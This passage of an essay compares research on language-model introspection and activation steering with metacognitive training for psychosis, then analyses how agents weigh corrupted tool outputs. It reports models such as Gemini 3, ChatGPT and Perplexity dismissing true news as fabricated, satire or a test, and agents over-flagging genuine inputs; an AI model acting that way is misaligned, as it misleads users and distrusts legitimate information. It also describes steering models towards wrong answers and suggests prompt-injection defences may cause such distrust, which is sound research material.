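The researchers added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both done well on the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers also offered "textual manipulation" as an answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These models may be detecting only that something is odd. The researchers could not test Claude this way because they had no access to its internal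 states.

A general sense that something is odd could still be a useful warning. But an agent that cannot distinguish a strange prompt from a change in its own internal state cannot determine whether deleting the prompt would help.

Models are also much better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. Across layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

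At one setting, the injections also led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think the detection is real, because at the settings they judged most reliable, Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made any of these absurd claims.

### Why models answer no

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. The researchers found features, or patterns of internal activity, that push the model towards answering "no" by default, and called them gates. A very large number of features earlier in the network each respond weakly to certain kinds of change. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept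 depended mostly on separate, later layers, which may explain how a model can detect an injection and still guess "apple".

Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, about 40% of its answers reported an injection, whether or not there was one. The researchers could follow the stages of training in another model, OLMo, and found that the ability to tell whether there was an injection appeared when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

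Some of the remaining failures seem to come from a learned reluctance to claim any inner states, so the model may sometimes detect an injection without reporting it. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A "yes" is then weaker evidence of an injection than before, though still about 9 times as likely with an injection as without one, and a "no" is much more informative.

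Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found something similar in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier exchange, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. After the model read a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The middle layers had carried a signal for "yes" that faded in the last few layers. But the same document cut the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%, so a developer cannot assume that an explanation will help.

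### Information that models carry but do not report

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered OLMo 3 32B's internal states for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe could find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. A probe did better than chance even on networks with random weights. The alteration evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so a model that can locate it may have no wider access to its own processing.

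Another November study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected a state representing pain into models. The state changed the models' behaviour and could still be read where they formed their answers, and they could be trained to name it without error. But when the researchers asked untrained models about the state, they reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control trials.

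Injections are artificial, but operators routinely quantize models, storing each parameter in fewer bits, for example four instead of 16. This saves memory but can make the model less accurate. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (October 2026), Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata asked four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits each parameter used.

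The 8-bit models answered much like the 16-bit originals. Some 4-bit models changed their answers, but not in a consistent direction, and Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes to general damage. Showing the models text they had written did not help. Yet a probe could identify the precision almost perfectly from the internal states after the first quantized layer. A similar classifier given only the text was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

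The researchers then trained a small add-on to report the number of bits. It soon got every answer right for the quantization method used in training. With other methods, it labelled all 8-bit models "16-bit", and even changing a setting within the same method caused many errors. The add-on had learned to recognise particular traces of quantization rather than reduced precision in general.

Izawa and colleagues compare this to anosognosia, unawareness of one's own deficit, as in Anton syndrome. They acknowledge that patients have lost a monitoring ability that models probably never had. The comparison fits the 4-bit models better than the 8-bit ones. If an 8-bit model writes almost the same text as the original, its answer that nothing is wrong may be close to true.

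### The comparison with hallucination

Concept injection invites a comparison with Charles Bonnet syndrome, which runs as follows:

1. In the syndrome, activity in the visual system produces an image of something that is not there. In concept injection, a researcher produces the activity for a concept that the text does not mention.
2. The false activity resembles the real kind. Hallucinated faces involve the brain's face area, and the injected pattern comes from the model's own response to a word.
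3. Patients can recognise the image as unreal. Models can sometimes report the concept as injected.
4. Recognition does not stop the activity. The image often stays, and the researcher keeps adding the pattern.
5. Therefore, a model can have something that functions like insight into a hallucination.

Steps 1 and 4 describe what happens and are hard to dispute. Step 2 is roughly right, although the injected pattern may carry meanings the researcher did not intend. Most of the doubt concerns step 3.

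In Lindsey's main test, the prompt warned the model that injections might occur. When he instead asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept as an intrusion. Patients get no warning before their first hallucination, though some need a doctor to explain it. Even with a warning, the model rarely detects injections, whereas most patients with the syndrome eventually know that the figures are unreal.

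Patients and models may also reach the conclusion in different ways. A woman might decide that the man by the window is unreal because he vanished when she turned on the light. She is inferring this from outside evidence. If a model inferred from its own strange output that it had been steered, Lindsey's internality criterion would not count this as introspection. That criterion suits research on introspection, but a user who needs a warning does not care how the model found the fault.

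The experiments also don't show that the model experiences anything. Patients see a figure, but a model that says an injected thought "feels" intrusive has learned from text in which people describe their feelings, and it might use the same words without feeling anything. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his results. The comparison in step 5 can therefore only be about function, and the function is unreliable.

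### Noticing an injection and resisting it

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms. To see whether models that detect injections also resist their influence, they then steered five of the models towards particular wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The table shows how often each model gave the intended wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

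| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after the training, so teaching a model to detect injections is not enough to protect it from them. This does not mean that noticing an injection weakens a model. Strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, which did not count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. The extra training also damaged other abilities. Because the study compares whole models, it does not show whether a model resisted better when it noticed an injection.

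Models sometimes recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered practical questions. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised this rate to 14.8%. Without that instruction, the four smaller models corrected themselves in less than 1% of their answers.

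The recovery was often incomplete. When steered towards body positions, Llama began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, then corrected itself, but its new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. The model seems to have detected the problem largely from the text it had already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the same kind of off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often, and about 95% of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about half when the steering was still active.

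## Metacognitive training for people with psychosis

Rivera and Africa taught models to report injected states, and the models became easier to steer. Therapists who treat psychosis similarly worry that a person may learn to notice errors of judgment in general and still hold a delusion as firmly as before. Metacognitive training (MCT) is the best-studied attempt to teach this skill. The psychologists Steffen Moritz and Todd Woodward published the first study of it in 2007, and researchers have since run more than 40 clinical trials, according to *Metacognition and Self-Disturbances in Schizophrenia* (2026).

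### What happens in the sessions

A therapist usually leads a small group through slides for 45 to 60 minutes. Each module has its own topic and doesn't depend on earlier ones, so new members can join in any week. The original programme had eight modules, and the developers later added two.

| Module | Topic | Typical exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explaining events | Finding several possible causes for an event, including chance |
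| 2 and 7 | Jumping to conclusions | Naming an object while a drawing of it appears piece by piece |
| 3 | Changing beliefs | Rating explanations of a story again as each new picture appears |
| 4 and 6 | Understanding other people | Guessing what someone in a picture feels, and what else one would need to know |
| 5 | Memory | Studying a scene, then saying what was in it and how sure one is |
| 8 | Mood | Questioning gloomy generalisations |
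| 9 and 10 | Self-esteem and stigma | Discussing personal strengths and how to deal with prejudice |

The exercises do not directly address participants' own delusions or voices. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him might decide from a few lines that a drawing shows a lemon, then find that the finished drawing shows a frog. The therapist explains how hasty decisions can contribute to delusions and gives examples from daily life, but does not ask him to defend his belief about the neighbours or try to prove it wrong.

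One reason for this approach is that confrontation can drive people away. Another is that people with delusions also make these errors on material unrelated to their delusions. The developers took this to mean that the errors help to produce delusions and are not just a result of them. If so, practice on drawings might eventually weaken a belief about the neighbours.

The developers were at first so cautious that they did not tell participants how the exercises related to psychosis. In *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, Moritz, Menon and colleagues (2022) recall that a participant then asked, "Why are we doing this?" Every module now answers that question and stresses that people without psychosis make the same errors. Participants also receive a yellow card summarising the main lessons, to carry and read in stressful moments. The card is sensible because research on the sleeper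 effect suggests that a warning works best if it comes to mind when a person needs it.

### Jumping to conclusions

A person jumps to conclusions if they decide on very little evidence. Psychologists usually test this with the beads task. One jar contains 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, and another contains the reverse. The experimenter secretly picks a jar and draws beads from it one at a time, and the participant can ask for more beads before saying which jar they came from.

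Before the first draw, each jar has a probability of 50%. A red bead is about 5.7 times (85/15) as likely to come from the mostly red jar as from the other, so drawing one raises the probability of the mostly red jar to 85%. If the bead goes back and the next one is also red, the odds rise to about 32 to 1, or 97%. If the second bead is blue, the two draws cancel out and the probability returns to 50%. A harder version uses 60:40 jars.

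| Beads drawn, all red | Mostly red jar, 85:15 | Mostly red jar, 60:40 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 60% |
| Two | 97% | 69% |
| Three | 99% | 77% |

Researchers commonly count anyone who decides after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions. That label is harsh for someone who has seen two red beads in the 85:15 version, because they have a 97% chance of being right. More beads would raise that chance only slightly, and a bored participant may reasonably choose to stop. Stopping after two beads is harder to defend in the 60:40 version, where the chance of being right is at most 69%.

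Lopez-Morinigo, Sánchez-Escribano Martínez and colleagues gave both versions of the beads task to 77 outpatients in Madrid with schizophrenia or related disorders (*A pilot 1-year follow-up randomised controlled trial comparing metacognitive training to psychoeducation*, 2023). Before treatment, 42 of them decided within two beads in the easier version and 38 did so in the harder one. Many apparently did not wait for more beads when each bead was less informative. They may have been hasty or, as Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues acknowledge, they may have misunderstood the task.

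### Overconfidence and resistance to correction

Overconfidence in errors means being too sure of wrong answers. Suppose people study a picture of a beach with no towel in it. Many will later remember a towel, because beaches usually have them. Someone who says "I think there was one" has made an ordinary mistake and will probably check if it matters, but someone who is certain has no reason to check. The certain person's confidence is poorly calibrated because it is too high, and it lacks sensitivity because it does not separate false memories from true ones.

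The third target is the bias against disconfirmatory evidence, a failure to revise a belief when new evidence conflicts with it. In the module on changing beliefs, the group sees the last picture of a story first. It might show a man running out of a shop with a bag, and a participant might be 80% sure he is a thief. The next picture shows a bus about to leave. If that picture is four times as likely when the man is an honest customer as when he is a thief, the participant's confidence should fall to 50%, but someone with this bias stays close to 80%.

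*Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia and their relationship with neurocognition* (2026) notes that the last two errors resemble the self-certainty that the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale measures. However, it adds that in people with a first episode of psychosis, clinical insight is linked more reliably to self-reflectiveness than to self-certainty or hasty decisions. Moritz and colleagues also acknowledge that some patients do not show the biases the programme covers. These patients may be practising something they already do well.

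### Effects on delusions and hallucinations

In *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)* (April 2025), Meinhart, Sauvé and colleagues reviewed eight meta-analyses of the training and two re-analyses. The table shows their main results in standard deviations, so 0.5 means an improvement of half the usual spread between patients.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
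| Delusions | 24 | 0.64 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| Positive symptoms | 35 | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 9 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.43 |

Positive symptoms include delusions and hallucinations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.64 means the average trained patient does better than about 74% of untrained patients, and an effect of 0.27 means the average trained patient does better than about 61%.

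Meinhart and colleagues recalculated all of these figures from the largest of the ten analyses, *Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis* (Penney, Sauvé and colleagues, 2022). Other meta-analyses found effects on delusions of between 0.13 and 0.41, and two of them were compatible with no effect. Results also varied so much between trials that a new trial could plausibly find an effect on delusions anywhere from −0.50 to 1.78.

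Of the meta-analyses they could rate, Meinhart and colleagues rated two as low in quality, including the one behind the table, and the rest as critically low. Their checklist is strict, and a review can lose marks for omissions such as not reporting who funded each trial. A low rating therefore does not show that the effects are wrong, but it is a reason to trust their exact size less.

The benefits seem to last for at least a year. Penney and colleagues found that trained patients kept their advantage, but did not add to it, during the year after treatment. Few trials followed patients for longer.

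### Whether the training changes belief more than experience

The training's effect on delusions is more than twice its effect on hallucinations. A natural explanation is that it improves judgment without changing perception. After eight sessions, a woman who hears a voice may still hear it just as clearly but be less sure that it belongs to her dead brother. Similarly, people with Charles Bonnet syndrome keep seeing figures after they have learned that nobody is there.

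The result for hallucinations may even overstate how much patients' experiences changed. One of the standard interviews, the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales, rates how often voices occur and how loud they are, but also how much they distress the person and where the person believes they come from. A patient's hallucination score could therefore improve just because the patient thinks differently about the voice, even if the voice itself is the same.

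But the gap could have other causes. The result for hallucinations comes from only nine studies, and their patients may have differed from those in the 24 studies of delusions. Some patients probably had few or no hallucinations before the training, so they had little room to improve. Penney and colleagues also found signs of publication bias for hallucinations, meaning that studies with disappointing results may be missing. Correcting for this would probably widen the gap.

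The idea that better judgment weakens the delusions has a more serious problem. In the same meta-analysis, the training reduced the cognitive biases it targets by only 0.16, much less than it reduced delusions. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* (2024), a review of earlier reviews, reports that even this small effect disappeared when researchers counted only high-quality studies or included later follow-ups.

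Penney and colleagues suggest that the beads task and similar tests may measure the biases poorly, so the real change could be larger. Alternatively, the delusions may improve because participants spend hours in a friendly group, learn that everyone makes mistakes, and get help with their mood. A trial could test the first explanation by recruiting only people who hear voices and recording separately how often the voices occur and how strongly each person believes in them. If conviction fell while the voices continued as before, the case for a change in belief would be much stronger.

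### Effects on insight

The Madrid trial tested insight directly. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues randomly assigned patients to eight weekly sessions of either metacognitive training or psychoeducation, which covered subjects such as daily living, physical health and the illness itself. Both groups therefore met weekly with a therapist. The interviewer who rated the patients did not know which group they were in.

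The researchers needed 102 patients at the end of the trial, but the COVID-19 pandemic stopped recruitment at 77. They analysed only the 34 who had attended at least four sessions, and 28 of those remained after a year. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of clinical or cognitive insight. On total clinical insight, the training group did better by 0.52 standard deviations just after treatment and by 0.21 a year later. With so few patients, either difference could easily have arisen by chance, but the trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit.

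After a year, the trained group's insight had improved significantly, by 0.67 standard deviations, whereas the psychoeducation group's improvement of 0.46 was not significant. This does not show that the training worked better, because the trained patients started with less insight (14.7 points against 16.9) and were still slightly behind after a year (17.0 against 17.5). In the training group, patients who left before the fourth session had been better at relabelling their symptoms than those who stayed, so the analysis excluded some of the patients with the least room to improve.

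The results for jumping to conclusions need the same caution. In the 60:40 beads task, the number of trained patients who decided within two beads fell from nine of 18 to two, while in the psychoeducation group it stayed at five. The trial's abstract presents this difference as an advantage over psychoeducation, but the statistical tests compared each group only with its own earlier results.

In October 2026, Goncalves, Ochoa and colleagues published a much larger analysis, *Baseline cognitive insight moderates the efficacy of metacognitive training for psychosis*. They combined the individual records of 614 people from 13 studies, 355 of whom had received the training. All had filled in the Beck scale beforehand. The researchers found that the benefit depended on how much cognitive insight people had at the start.

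The next table compares the improvement of trained people with that of controls who started in the same band.

| Measure | Least insight at start | Middle | Most insight at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Self-reflectiveness | 0.51 | −0.14 | −0.06 |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. Self-certainty followed the same pattern, with training reducing it by 0.52 standard deviations in the third of people who were most certain before training and by almost nothing in the least certain third. People with extreme scores tend to move towards the average even without treatment, but this should affect trained people and controls alike, so it does not easily explain the differences.

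At the start, 26.5% of the participants already had high cognitive insight, which Goncalves and colleagues define as a composite score of 10 or more. They argue that such people have little room to improve, so including them made the training look weaker in earlier trials. But the highest possible score is 27, so these participants did have room to improve. More likely, they did not have the problem the training is meant to treat.

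The pattern is fairly consistent but weak. The difference in benefit between people with low and high starting scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in outcomes. Some of the studies may have had no control group of their own, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for differences between studies, but they had too little follow-up data to tell whether the gains lasted. It is also not known whether gains of this size affect daily life.

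### Objections to the evidence

Critics can first question the quality of the trials. Participants always know which treatment they are receiving, and may report improvement because they expect it. Thirteen of the 43 studies that Penney and colleagues reviewed were not randomised trials. Penney and colleagues report that leaving those studies out did not change the direction of any result, but reduced the effect on cognitive biases to a trend. Goncalves and colleagues cite an earlier grading of the evidence that strongly recommended the training for delusions. For metacognition itself, it gave the training a grade of 4, the lowest of the grades they cite, mainly because of a high risk of bias and conflicting results.

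The developers have also been closely involved in the research. Moritz is an author of all three large analyses above. Penney and colleagues limited his role to checking that their literature search was complete, and he did not select studies, extract data or take part in the analysis. Meinhart and colleagues excluded one unfavourable meta-analysis from their calculations because it had misclassified treatments, and cited a critique that Moritz had led. But they included a corrected version by the original team, which found an effect of only 0.19 on positive symptoms.

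Independent work has had mixed results. The Madrid team, which worked without the founders' involvement, found no significant advantage for insight. A Dutch trial of 154 patients, whose protocol Moritz had approved, found no effect on delusions. Moritz and colleagues reply that many of the Dutch patients were acutely ill, which may have disrupted the groups. They now recommend group training for mild to moderate delusions and individual sessions for more severe ones. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a new trial. In *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia*, the Brescia psychiatrists Barlati, Nibbio and Vita (2024) count the training among the evidence-based treatments, though they rely largely on the same meta-analyses.

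The most important objection for insight is that the Beck scale asks people to judge their own judgment. An overconfident person may also overestimate how open-minded they are. Training could make this problem worse, because participants spend weeks hearing that certainty is risky and then answer a questionnaire about how certain they are. Some may have learned the expected answers, like David's patient who repeated explanations she had overheard.

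Goncalves and colleagues accept the problem but argue that the scores are still informative. For example, the link between low self-reflectiveness and worse symptoms four years later remains after adjusting for cognitive test performance. This is good evidence that the scale measures something real in people who have not been coached, but weaker evidence that a higher score after training means better judgment.

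The scale also cannot detect excessive doubt, because people who doubt everything score well on it. Testing whether training lowers confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones would require questions with known answers.

### Insight and low mood

Greater insight might also make people unhappy. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which patients with more clinical insight had lower mood, and other studies have found a similar link for cognitive insight, particularly self-reflectiveness. The link is fairly well supported, but the evidence that insight causes low mood is much weaker. People may become demoralised when they realise they have a serious illness, but people who are already depressed may take a darker view of everything about themselves, including their health, and so score higher on insight scales. Studies have not confirmed that insight raises the risk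 of suicide.

In the Madrid trial, the trained patients' mood did not get worse as their insight improved. After a year, they had improved 0.76 standard deviations more than the psychoeducation group on one measure of depression, a difference of borderline statistical significance. A second depression scale showed no significant difference. The sessions on mood, self-esteem and stigma may have helped, but Penney and colleagues describe a German study of 176 patients in which psychotic symptoms and cognitive biases increased after the modules on mood and self-esteem. The study had no control group, so the patients might have got worse at that point anyway.

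## Training models to weigh inputs without doubting everything

People who doubt everything score well on the Beck scale, and a test of an AI agent can have the same flaw. If every input in the test is corrupted, an agent that rejects everything gets full marks.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the ability to tell bad inputs from good ones from the general tendency to call inputs bad. Suppose an agent's suspicion of sound inputs varies from one to the next and follows a bell curve, and its suspicion of corrupted inputs follows a second curve with a higher centre. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the agent flags an input. A tester can work out the sensitivity from how often the agent flags each kind of input:

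d′ = z(share of corrupted inputs flagged) − z(share of sound inputs flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(93%) is about 1.5. The table compares three imaginary agents. Its last column assumes one input in ten is corrupted.

| Agent | d′ | Corrupted inputs flagged | Sound inputs flagged | Chance that a flagged input is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
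| Original | 1 | 31% | 7% | 34% |
| Same sensitivity, lower threshold | 1 | 93% | 69% | 13% |
| Higher sensitivity, original threshold | 3 | 93% | 7% | 61% |

The second agent is no better than the original at telling corrupted inputs from intact ones, and its flags are now less informative. A test with only corrupted inputs would not show this, because the second and third agents would both score 93% and seem to have gained insight.

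Real models differ in the same two ways. GPT-5.4, judging tool calls in the TRUST-BENCH tests, rejected 78% of malicious calls and 80% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. In Zhang and Stadie's study, models inspecting news articles flagged 98% of the fabricated ones and 46% of the genuine ones. Their d′ was about 2.2, so their problem was a low threshold. If the bell curves describe these models fairly well, then with a higher threshold they could flag only 10% of genuine articles and still catch about 81% of the fabricated ones.

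The same analysis applies to an agent's confidence in its own answers. Liu and colleagues describe meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, apart from any general tendency to be confident. Researchers divide it by d′ for the task, because otherwise a model could score well just because the task was easy. A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence reflects all the information behind its answers.

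### When more suspicion pays

The best threshold depends on how common corrupted inputs are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Take the Compare instruction that Yang and colleagues tested, which told agents to compare tool returns with what they already knew. With corrupted search results, it reduced adoption of the false answer by 7.8 percentage points. With correct results, it reduced accuracy by 3.3 points. If a share p of searches return corrupted results, the instruction improves accuracy overall only if

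7.8p > 3.3(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 3.3/11.1, or about 30%. Even this assumes that every time an agent avoids the false answer, it gives the right one instead. If it does so only half the time, the break-even point rises to 46%.

The 7.8-point reduction also slightly overstates the benefit of the instruction, because agents with and without it did not encounter the false answers on exactly the same questions. When Yang and colleagues compared matching cases, the reduction was 5.3 points, which puts the break-even point at about 38%.

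These averages hide a large difference between models. The instruction lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 19.2 points when results were correct, so it would raise that model's overall accuracy only if more than about 70% of results were corrupted. The other five models lost 0.1 points on average, and their break-even point is about 2%. An operator should therefore measure this loss on the model in use. The Verify instruction, under which an agent checks further when it finds a conflict, also breaks even at about 2% across all six models, though the margin of error extends up to 18%.

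Real tools probably fail much less often than 30% of the time. The fault detector in *Outcome Monitors* flagged 0.8% of recorded responses from public tools. Given that rate and the 7.8-point figure, Compare would lower overall accuracy by about 3.2 points. It could still be worth using if passing on a false result did more than about 50 times as much harm as losing a right answer, which is possible for a drug dose but not for a quiz question.

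### Models that reject true news

Every language model has a training cutoff, the date its training data ends. People use the model for months or years after that date, so it regularly receives true reports of events that are not in that data. Several widely used models have treated such reports as false.

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 of the date. "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025," he wrote, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. When he showed it news articles and images, it called them fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

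Karpathy's claim about the date was plausible. Companies release models months after the training data ends, so a model should expect the current date to be later than anything in that data. Without an internet connection, the model could not verify his articles, and people do try to trick chatbots, but the articles only had to confirm something already probable.

Access to a search engine does not always solve the problem. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a first-hand account from February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model gave the correct name, but its reasoning about the search results included the line "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." Its reasoning on another question described the results as "almost certainly simulated" and the situation as probably a test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, by another user,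 who writes an AI newsletter, reports that the model's reasoning treated a nonfiction draft about 2025 as fiction.

In the February account, Gemini 3 Pro rejected the news in its reasoning but relied on it in its answers, which were nearly always reasonable. This resembles double bookkeeping in psychosis. The cause is uncertain. Text about late 2025 written before the cutoff must have been mostly forecasts and fiction, so the model may have learned to read such dates as hypothetical. A commenter on the account suggested that the behaviour might be a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that the model reads. If so, a defence against corrupted inputs made the model treat sound inputs as suspect.

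On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked four chatbots about it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* notes that the magazine used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search service Perplexity. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It blamed the "confusion" on factors such as sensational headlines and social media misinformation, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Gemini got it right.

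WIRED blamed the training cutoff, but the Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Two days later, the center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The center concludes that the chatbot's software is inconsistent about when it searches. If so, the model had no news reports in its context window when it gave the first answer, and training it to weigh evidence better would not have helped. However, Republic World (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT did draw on news articles about the capture and still called them speculative. Both explanations could be right, for different conversations.

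The denials also cast doubt on the user's other sources. Perplexity's answer to WIRED was that claims of a capture "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". A user who believed this would have trusted accurate newspapers less.

These are individual cases involving models that have since had successors, so they do not show how often current models make this mistake. Measuring that requires true claims that a model cannot check from memory, and separate scores for true and false claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used 240 false claims and 40 true ones about events after a model's cutoff, so a model that called every claim false would be right 86% of the time. A model's training data may still give it some basis for judging claims about later events. When asked the basis for its verdicts, the model reported no reliable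 basis for more than half of the false claims about the Paris Olympics, but for only 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum, a subject of much older conspiracy theories.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates less than Sonnet 4.6 and is less sycophantic (less prone to telling users what they want to hear), but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The increase in these responses is a change in tone, so it isn't evidence that Sonnet 5 rejects more true inputs.

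### Rewarding honest confidence

Yang and colleagues did not train any model with a reward for stating its confidence accurately. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues used such a reward to train agents that use tools in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (January 2026).

They first measured how tools affect confidence. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered questions without tools, then with a tool and instructions for using it, and finally after training with the tool. The table shows its average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

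| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code, AIME 2024 mathematics | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often stops with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats getting results as a sign that it is right. This is plausible, but the search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the subject may explain part of the difference. Without training, the code tool also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 49%, so the model may have lost confidence because it used the tool badly. Error messages also wouldn't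 reveal the fault that Yang and colleagues planted, where the code ran normally but returned a wrong number.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The agent had to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. An earlier reward of this kind gives 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the square of the gap between q and the result:

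- Right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- Wrong answer: −q²

A model with probability p of being right gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence as p, so the reward encourages honest confidence estimates. But that average is only p². On a hard question with a 10% chance of success, it is 0.01 points, hardly more than the zero the model could get by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. In one experiment with this reward, Qwen2.5-3B became much better calibrated, but its accuracy on Natural Questions was only 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary search training.

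Xuan and colleagues changed the reward so that any right answer earns at least 1 point and no wrong answer earns more than zero:

- Right answer: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]
- Wrong answer: −β₂q²

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the score. If both are 1, reporting confidence honestly still earns the highest score on average, and the hard question now earns an average of 0.11 points instead of 0.01.

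The next table compares ordinary search training with training on the new reward, using 1,000 factual questions from a dataset that neither training method used. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

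| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.61 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.44 → 0.15 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.29 → 0.11 | 0.87 → 0.93 |

Calibration error fell by about two thirds, while the ranking score rose by only about six points. So most of the benefit seems to come from models being less confident overall, which is a change of threshold. The smaller improvement in ranking is a gain in sensitivity, because lowering every confidence by the same rule would not change the ranking.

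The agents had trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but they were also better calibrated when searching the live web, with almost no change in accuracy. The same reward helped an agent that ran code, though its calibration error on the hard AIME 2024 problems fell only from 0.69 to 0.57.

Xuan and colleagues did not plant false tool results, so their study does not show whether such an agent would lose confidence when it received them. They also tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

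### Predicting one's own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined what models learn from this kind of training. They trained ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, a model had to predict the probability that it would choose the right option. The test questions covered topics not in the training set.

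Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the researchers used a probe to read the models' predictions from their internal states, and these had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair because the two measurements used different methods.

The trained predictions could reflect accuracy or only consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one option. Yax and colleagues defined consistency as 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0 on that question.

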